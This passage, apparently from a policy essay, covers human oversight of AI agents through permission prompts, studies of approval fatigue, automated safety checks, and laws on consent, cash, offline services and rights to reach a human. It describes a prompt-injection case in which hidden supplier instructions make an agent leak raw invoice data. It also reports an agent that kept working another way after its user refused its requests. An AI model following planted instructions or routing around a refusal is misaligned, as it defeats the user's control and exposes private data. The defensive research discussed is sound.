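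Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful, and its user approves 93 percent of them regardless of their content. On average, she refuses 7 percent of the harmful requests and 7 percent of the harmless ones, so she stops 0.7 harmful actions and blocks about 69 useful ones. If the agent makes 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, she stops an average of seven harmful actions and lets 93 through. She has ten times as many prompts to answer but still stops only 7 percent of the harmful actions.

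The result is very different if her approval depends on the risk. In August 2026 Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones. Applied to the 1,000 requests, those rates give:

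| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped, out of 10 | Harmless requests refused, out of 990 | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the content | 0.7 | 69 | 93.0% |
| Decides like Yan's participants | 6.0 | 58 | 93.6% |
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |

The careless reviewer and the attentive one would look almost the same in a company's statistics, although the attentive one stops more than eight times as much harm.

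Real users would probably do worse than Yan's participants. More than a third of the actions in the simulation overreached, which gave participants reason to stay alert, and the study took only about 11 minutes, which gave them little time to become careless. But not every approval of an overreaching action was a mistake. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68 percent of the overreaching actions.

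Yan also let 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall they blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach, yet they reported feeling about as much in control as the other participants. Perhaps setting the rules reassured them that the agent would request only things they wanted, but the study did not test this. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

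### Harmless steps that add up to something forbidden

Even a user who reads every prompt can approve a series of harmless steps that together do what she has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing on the prompt would make her refuse. To spot the problem, she would have to remember her original restriction and know how the agent made the file.

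In a study published in November 2026, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about permission requests, using four kinds of prompt. Half of the requests were unsafe. With a conventional prompt, which briefly described the next action, participants approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. When the prompt added the exact details of the action, they approved 43 percent. When it also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done, they approved 33 percent.

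The last version contained the same facts as the log but put the cumulative consequence in plain words, explaining for instance that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. With this version, participants approved 24 percent of the unsafe requests. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that it lowered approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but its advantage is uncertain because the true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version.

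Better information also took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with a conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the one that stated the consequence. Someone who gets 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27. Few people would keep this up for long, particularly if nearly every request turned out to be safe.

The researchers also used the software behind the new prompt to block unsafe actions without asking anyone. Out of 120 attacks on each of two AI agents, successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. This worked because the software had a full record of where each file came from. When some of the records were missing, the agents completed only 77 percent of the legitimate tasks, because the software blocked whatever it could not trace.

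### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's August 2026 paper argues that the way companies design agents undermines the human oversight those companies recommend, a more basic problem than badly written prompts. It summarises this problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Two of its authors had argued in 2025 against building fully autonomous agents.

A user checks the agent's plans, tools and results while doing her own work, and they appear faster than she can read them. Approving routine requests encourages quick, habitual thinking, and people do not easily switch to careful analysis mid-task. Over time she may also lose the skill she needs to recognise a mistake, as the endoscopists seem to have done. The paper builds on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator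 is to take over in the rare emergency when she is most needed.

The paper also warns of a possible feedback loop, though it does not show that this has happened. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may use it in training. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make users even less careful.

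The evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits the claim about fatigue, but a break might reverse it. Even early in a session, they missed about 83 percent of dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only a small part of their failure. The evidence of lasting decline comes mostly from other kinds of work, such as writing essays with AI, and may not apply to someone who approves an agent's actions for a few minutes a day.

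Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it is still working. People might still learn which requests matter, as many of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had. But people get little feedback if harmful requests are rare and most careless approvals do no harm.

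Some of the paper's remedies make people think before they approve. For example, the program could ask a reviewer to record her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation. An organisation could plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them, and could require reviewers to take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. It could also choose reviewers who do not benefit from approving the agent's output. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that discourage them from relying on AI. Most of these measures suit a hospital or a bank better than a traveller trying to get home, who has no colleague to take over when she is tired.

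### Fewer prompts and firmer limits

If people cannot review hundreds of requests well, an agent could ask them about only a few. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them but only 3 percent of its individual permission requests. They evidently pay some attention to plans. But they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a threat.

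A sandbox confines the agent to certain files and connections, which reduces the need for prompts and protects the user whether or not she is paying attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84 percent. The protection depends on the sandbox's settings, though, and an agent that books flights needs access to the outside world.

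Users can also set firm limits in their own words. Participants in Li and colleagues' experiment wrote rules such as never sending a tax form to other people, and the software correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules. The other three failed because they were too vague, as with "don't touch my photos".

Making actions reversible limits the harm from a bad approval. Anthropic lets its agent edit files inside a project without asking because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions should require extra confirmation. The traveller might then see no prompt when her agent puts a free hold on a seat, but a prominent one before it buys a non-refundable ticket. Stop buttons also help if the user is watching. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent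 Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 agents and recommends that regulators require controls for interrupting an agent and taking over from it. But it notes that designers still have to decide what happens to a half-finished action.

A refusal should also bind the agent. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that he had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and it then stopped asking and carried on another way. He could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had tried to set. Finding another way is often useful, as when an agent can finish the job without the private file it first asked for. But the user needs to be able to refuse an aim as well as one way of achieving it.

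Automated checks go furthest in replacing the user's judgment. Anthropic made its check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps. In the test with 1,053 dangerous commands, the check blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Requiring both the check and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943, or just under 90 percent, so the human prompt would have added almost nothing for commands like these.

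The check is less useful for enforcing a particular user's wishes. In the 50 work sessions that Li and colleagues replayed, an earlier version blocked only 6 of the 291 actions that went beyond what users had first approved. It screened for actions that were dangerous in themselves, and deleting a folder can look routine unless the software takes into account that the user had agreed only to work on a different one.

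An automated check can therefore make a user safer while involving her less in each decision. If the check is on by default and she leaves it on, she has accepted letting a model decide, which resembles general consent in medicine. This could be sensible, and an informed user might choose it. But she oversees the agent only to the extent that she also reads its plans, sets its limits or can undo its work.

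### People who never see the prompt

An agent can also affect people who never see a prompt. Anthropic describes a case where a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared computer system. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. A prompt might have helped the user correct the mistake, but if the job was someone else's, that person would not have seen the prompt.

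Private messages raise the same problem. In Yan's simulation, 12 of the 34 people who approved each action let the agent read private messages it did not need for its task. If the traveller does this, she also exposes what her friends have written to her, perhaps including an illness one of them told her about in confidence. She cannot consent to that on her friend's behalf, even though she can accept a risk to her own bank account.

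Requiring consent from everyone mentioned in a mailbox would make email agents unusable. People have always shared some of what others tell them, and nobody expects an office worker to get every correspondent's permission before an assistant opens the post. But users have less reason to be careful when the harm would fall on someone else, so improving permission prompts is an unreliable way to protect other people. They need protection that works even when the user is careless. Anthropic's check, for example, has default rules against sending private data to outsiders and against changing shared resources or jobs that the agent did not create.

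## Laws that try to keep refusal possible

Legislators can create rights that last longer than the protective rules in a developer's software, which the developer can change with the next update. Some laws count a person's consent only if she could have refused. Others preserve an older way of doing things, such as paying in cash, or entitle people to deal with a human. Legislators wrote most of these laws without AI agents in mind, but the laws can help someone who wants no agent at all, unlike a right to choose one's own agent.

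### Consent that is "freely given"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets companies use personal data only on one of six legal grounds. One is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Under the regulation's recitals, consent is not free if a person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse "without detriment". Regulators therefore look at whether a company requires consent to data uses its service doesn't need, whether users can accept one use of their data and refuse another, and whether the company has much more power than they do.

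An assistant that rebooks a traveller's flight has to read her ticket, for example, but it doesn't have to use her other messages to choose advertisements. She should be able to refuse that use and still have her flight rebooked. Like the judges in *Henningsen*, a regulator can apply the rule without asking why each user agreed.

Employees can rarely give valid consent under this rule. In joint guidelines from 2020, European data protection authorities reasoned that workers who refuse may fear for their jobs even if nobody has threatened them. The authorities allowed for exceptions, such as when a film crew wants to film in part of an office. The employer can then ask the people who sit there for consent, provided that anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming.

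In 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined a local subsidiary of the accounting firm PwC €150,000 for asking its staff to consent to the use of their data. PwC was relying on other legal grounds, so it had given employees the false impression that the decision was theirs. The law can likewise stop an employer from claiming that staff agreed to have their use of an AI assistant recorded, but staff can't necessarily refuse, because the employer may still be allowed to record it if it can show a legitimate need.

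### What Meta charged for refusing

Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, chose ads for Facebook and Instagram users by combining data from its own services with data about what they did on other websites and apps. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice, ruling on a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, held that a dominant company can obtain valid consent, but that its dominance is an important reason to doubt that the consent is valid. Users must be able to refuse tracking that the service doesn't need and still use the service. Meta had to offer those who refused an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

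Meta took up the suggestion of a fee in November 2023, when it gave European users a choice between agreeing to full tracking and paying for a version without ads, at €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone. Someone who used Instagram on her phone would have paid about €156 a year to refuse tracking.

Hardly anyone pays to avoid tracking, even when the price is low. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which filed a complaint against Meta, quotes the head of a company that runs similar screens for websites. He said that 99.9 percent of visitors agree to tracking when the alternative costs €1.99. noyb also cites research in which only 3 to 10 percent of people wanted personalised ads. Both figures can be right, because many people who would rather not be tracked don't care enough to pay. In that case, the 99.9 percent figure reflects reluctance to pay much more than approval of tracking.

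A second law, the Digital Markets Act, made the fee harder to defend. Since March 2024 it has required the largest platforms to get GDPR-standard consent before combining personal data from different services. They must also offer anyone who refuses a less personalised but equivalent service. That July, Fortune (2024) reported the European Commission's preliminary view that Meta's two options did not meet this requirement.

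In April 2025 the Commission confirmed that view and fined Meta €200 million. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, its main reason was that Meta had offered no equivalent free alternative, and it also thought the subscription was too expensive to leave users a meaningful choice. The fine covered only March to November 2024, because Meta then added a third option (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). But in Britain, where the Digital Markets Act doesn't apply, the data protection regulator welcomed a choice between tracking and payment in 2025, after Meta set the price at £2.99 a month on the web.

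### Is the free alternative as good?

The third option is free and uses less personal data to select ads, but it interrupts users with ad breaks. The European Commission (2025) announced in December that Meta had committed to giving people an effective choice between this option and full tracking, and Meta introduced new screens the following month.

BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), an analysis by the main federation of European consumer groups, finds Meta's new screens only slightly better. The first screen asks whether the user wants to pay for no ads or continue with ads. She learns that she can have ads with less tracking only after she picks ads. The previous version was worse because it told her she was "all set" after the first choice. BEUC thinks most people stopped there and stayed on full tracking, and the new version probably shows them that option as already selected.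 BEUC, which had complained to regulators about Meta, inferred this from the screens and did not have Meta's usage figures.

BEUC also argues that the ad breaks make the option unequal, since a lack of data doesn't force Meta to interrupt anyone. Meta's problem is lost revenue. If each user brought in €6 a month with full tracking and €3 with less, and 30 percent of users chose less tracking, revenue would fall by 15 percent. Ad breaks that raised the €3 to €4.50 would halve that loss even if nobody went back to full tracking, and they would also give people a reason to go back. An outsider can't easily tell which of these effects a company wants.

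The law makes Meta bear the cost of users' refusals. Barczentewicz's *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* criticises the Commission for being willing to disregard the economic harm to the company. This objection has some force if lower revenue leads to a worse product for everyone, or if small businesses depend on well-targeted ads. But if a company may recover the whole cost from the people who refuse, it can make refusing as unpleasant as it likes.

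The fine equaled about half a day of Meta's worldwide revenue, so it can't have been the main reason for Meta's changes. The Commission can also impose daily penalties for continued non-compliance, up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, which for Meta would be more than $20 million a day. BEUC attributes the changes of 2025 and 2026 to that threat. In March, more than two years after Meta first asked its users to pay or agree, BEUC called on the Commission to impose these penalties where appropriate.

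### Geneva's right to an offline life

People can't stop dealing with the tax office the way they can leave Instagram. On 18 June 2023, 94.21 percent of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a new constitutional right to "digital integrity". Under Article 21A, published in SILGENEVE, the canton's official collection of laws, this includes the right to protection against abusive processing of personal data, to security online, to be forgotten, and to "une vie hors ligne", an offline life.

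The article doesn't define an offline life. When a parliamentary committee discussed the proposal, a Socialist member asked what it would change in practice. The answer, recorded in an Etat de Genève document, was largely that Geneva could set an example for Switzerland and that the state would have to make the matter a priority.

The most definite protection, Grand Conseil de Genève's *Loi sur l’administration en ligne* (2016), is older than the constitutional right. In force since 2019, it makes the canton's online services optional. They may not replace service at a counter or by post, or the right to receive official documents on paper. The law guarantees these alternatives but doesn't require them to be as good as the online services. An online service may not cost more than the same service at a counter, but the law doesn't stop the canton from charging more at the counter, and its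 article on access sets no opening hours or waiting times. The constitutional article makes this guarantee harder to abolish, because changing the article would take another popular vote.

Etat de Genève's *Cyberadministration à Genève* (2026) reports that 85 percent of Geneva residents completed at least one procedure online in the previous two years. People also completed 85 percent of everyday procedures, such as tax returns, online, and the share reached 95 to 99 percent in construction and education. The canton says it will keep its physical counters because of the right to digital integrity.

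The remaining 15 percent of everyday procedures still amounts to a lot of paperwork, which shows that a right can have many users even when most people no longer use it. The figure doesn't show how many of those residents were unable to use the website, how many objected to it, and how many were simply used to forms.

As people move online, each visit to the counter costs more. If staffing a counter costs 500,000 francs a year, each visit costs ten francs when 50,000 people come and 100 francs when 5,000 do. The canton can limit this increase by having one counter serve several offices. Online services also free some of the staff. According to the Etat de Genève, people make more than 300 online requests a day for extracts from the debt collection register. At five minutes each, 300 requests would take clerks a combined 25 hours.

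### When the right needs a budget

The canton has had more trouble applying digital integrity in its schools. About 14,000 lower secondary pupils and 2,000 teachers use Google's online software. Campaigners petitioned the canton to ask parents' permission before creating accounts, to stop using companies that don't respect privacy, and to make sure homework didn't depend on a screen.

The canton's executive, the Conseil d'Etat de Genève, replied in August 2026 in its *Rapport du Conseil d'Etat au Grand Conseil sur la pétition* (2026). It had taken precautions, such as giving pupils account names that outsiders could not trace to them. But it conceded that the Google software doesn't fully respect digital integrity, because Google can change the contract on its own and keeps the data on servers outside Switzerland.

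Four suppliers had answered the canton's inquiry about replacing Google's software, but none could meet all the schools' needs. The most complete product would cost 1.29 million francs a year, or about 81 francs per user, plus another 450,000 francs a year for staff during the first three years. The canton expected any replacement to work less well than Google's at first. One school has been testing open-source software and now hardly uses Google, but the canton has postponed a general replacement because of its finances. The vote in which more than nine in ten approved the right did not approve any money for it.

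A cheaper request in the petition was more successful. Teachers in compulsory schooling are to keep explaining homework in class before they post it online, so pupils don't need a device to find out what to do.

### Making businesses take cash

The canton's rules for its own offices don't stop a café from refusing cash. Swiss federal law requires people to accept banknotes, but businesses can avoid this by putting up a notice at the entrance (Béné, Pfeffer and Nicolet-dit-Félix, 2025, *Rapport de la commission de l’économie chargée d’étudier le projet de loi*). A customer who walks past the notice is treated as having agreed to it, much as Hess was when he drove into Massachusetts.

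Since late November 2025, Geneva has required restaurants, cafés and hotels to accept cash. A hotel that took only electronic payments sued, complaining that it would have to adapt its premises, train staff and pay for transporting money. In Cour de justice de Genève's *Décision du 23 janvier 2026 sur effet suspensif* (2026), the court refused to suspend the law, noting the hotel had not estimated these costs. In September the court dismissed the case. Blick's *Genève valide l'obligation d'accepter le paiement en espèces* (2026) reports that the judges considered the burden on business "relatively weak" and gave more weight to protecting consumers and their data, and to including old, young and vulnerable people. The hotel could still appeal to Switzerland's highest court.

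The evidence that people need this law is mixed. AVIVO, a pensioners' association, told legislators that 40 percent of people aged 65 and over had no credit card. But many of them may have debit cards, and one legislator pointed out that anyone who uses a cash machine already has a card they could pay with. Another, who had run a stand at a public event, said 87 percent of payments there were by card. AVIVO wanted to keep cash for only some years, while older people learned to use the alternatives. Others value cash for reasons such as privacy, control over spending, and the ability to pay when a banking system fails.

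The new duty to accept cash is also limited to hospitality businesses, where people can most easily go elsewhere. Someone who can't pay with cash at one café can usually walk to the next. A refusal is much harder to avoid on country buses, which a committee member said no longer sold tickets for cash, but the duty doesn't cover them.

Cash laws in the United States cover more of daily life. Food stores and other retailers in New York State have generally had to accept cash since 21 March 2026, according to *New York stores must accept cash. Here’s what holiday shoppers should know* (2026). Illinois will follow in 2028, for purchases under $500 at retailers where staff take payments in person (Szalinski, 2026, *Pritzker signs new laws requiring businesses to accept cash*). Shops there may refuse notes above $20. Such limits reduce the burden on shops and have little effect on customers buying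 groceries.

The EU may adopt a similar rule. Its member states want to ban nearly all refusals of cash, with exceptions such as remote purchases, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU agrees position on the digital euro* (2025). A European Parliament committee also backed mandatory acceptance, and the Cyprus News Agency reported that negotiations with the member states could begin after the committee's votes in June 2026. In a survey cited by BEUC (2026), 85 percent of people thought businesses should accept cash everywhere at no extra cost.

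That measures what people would like businesses to offer, not how often they would use it. BEUC also warns that bank branches and cash machines are disappearing. A shop's duty to accept banknotes doesn't help a customer who can't get any, so BEUC wants governments to guarantee access to cash as well.

Businesses pay for the till, and they probably pass some of the cost on to customers who use cards. Card payments also cost businesses money. A consumer advocate told the Geneva committee about a cheap card reader with a fee of 2.5 percent per sale, or half a franc on a bill of 20 francs. A café may therefore lose little by accepting cash if its customers often use it, but the till is harder to justify when only two or three people a day want to pay that way.

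### Rights to reach a human

Keeping a trained person available usually costs more than keeping a till, and legislators have left companies more ways out. Laws in the EU, California and Spain give people different things:

| Law | Where it applies | What a person can demand | Main exceptions | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects | That software alone not decide, or, under some exceptions, a human review | Decisions needed for a contract, authorised by law, or made with explicit consent | In force since May 2018 |
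| California's automated decision-making rules | Software that replaces human judgment on lending, housing, education, work or health care | Notice, an explanation, and a way to opt out | The company offers a human appeal instead; some hiring, admissions and work-allocation systems | In force since January 2026; existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service | Basic services, such as energy, transport and telecoms, and large companies | A person instead of an automated system | Most smaller companies outside the basic services | In force since December 2025, with 12 months to adapt |

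The European rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to escape it by having an employee press a button after the software has decided. In a 2023 case against Uber, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when the company closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, so the rule still applied. In December of that year, SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only calculated scores and that banks decided on loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily.

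California's regulators count a human as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This standard is sensible but hard to check from outside. Anthropic's testers also had the authority to refuse dangerous commands, and most of the testers still approved them.

The exception for appeals weakens California's right to opt out. A lender can let software reject a loan application if the applicant can appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision. The applicant then cannot choose a human decision-maker at the start, and the reviewer starts from the software's refusal. If software wrongly rejects 100 applicants, 20 appeal, and the reviewer reverses 15 of those decisions, 85 people are still wrongly denied loans. California does at least require companies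 to tell people beforehand that software will be involved, which the tuberculosis patients in Tanzania were not told.

Spain has the most exact standard for the alternative. Companies should answer 95 percent of calls asking for a person within three minutes on average. A company covered by the GDPR ordinarily has a month to respond to a request for human review. The traveller from the opening example would benefit more from the Spanish rule, because it covers passenger transport. If an airline cancelled her flight, she could ask for a person and would not have to give an AI agent access to her email. The person would still need the power to rebook her, since a quick answer from someone who can only read out the chatbot's reply is no improvement. Since June 2026, EU rules have given people a similar right when a firm uses a chatbot to sell them financial services at a distance.

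The deadlines in Spain and California fall at the turn of the year, so it is too early to know how many people will use either law. Even the older European right appears in few public records. In a 2022 review for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna drew on just over 70 judgments, regulators' decisions and guidance documents from across Europe. Many disputes are probably settled by phone and never reach a regulator, but people may also not know that software has decided their case.

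People seem to want the option to refuse AI, at least in customer service. In a survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner, 64 percent said they would prefer companies not to use AI for customer service, and their most common worry was that reaching a person would become harder. Many of them probably use chatbots anyway when the queue is long.

### Would safer products do more good?

All these laws directly protect only people who take some trouble, such as finding a menu, carrying banknotes or asking for a human. Safety duties also protect people who do nothing. Car brakes, for example, had to meet a standard whatever the buyer had signed. Data protection law has a similar duty. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that Meta may not use all the personal data it has for advertising without any limit on time or type of data. If only one user in 20 opts for less tracking under a consent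 rule, a limit on how long Meta may use the data still protects the other 19.

Most people can't judge dangers such as hijacked agents, so safety duties are likely to do more good there than another opt-out button. But these duties cover only what legislators recognise as harm. A patient may not want software to read her medical file even if the software is accurate and secure, and no safety standard will give her a way to refuse. Similarly, a library could help people who can't use an online service, without great expense, by employing someone to fill in forms for them, but this would not satisfy a resident who can use the website and objects to it.

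These rights can also help people who never use them, which is the best reply to the complaint that few people do. For example, a company's chatbot might receive 100,000 queries a month, with 20 percent of customers giving up on it and asking for a human. If each call to a person costs the company €5, it pays €100,000 a month. Improving the chatbot so that half as many customers needed a human would save the company €50,000 a month and benefit everyone who uses the chatbot. Without a right to a human, the company could save the whole €100,000 by removing its telephone number.

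A right to refuse works only if the provider loses something when people leave. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains why Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The government covered the railways' losses, so managers had little reason to keep customers, and those who left were the ones who would have complained most effectively. A right to speak to a human could keep chatbots bad in the same way if confident customers always use it, leaving the chatbot to people who don't know they have it. Regulators could watch for this by requiring companies to publish how many people ask for a human, how long they wait, and how often the human reverses the software's decision.
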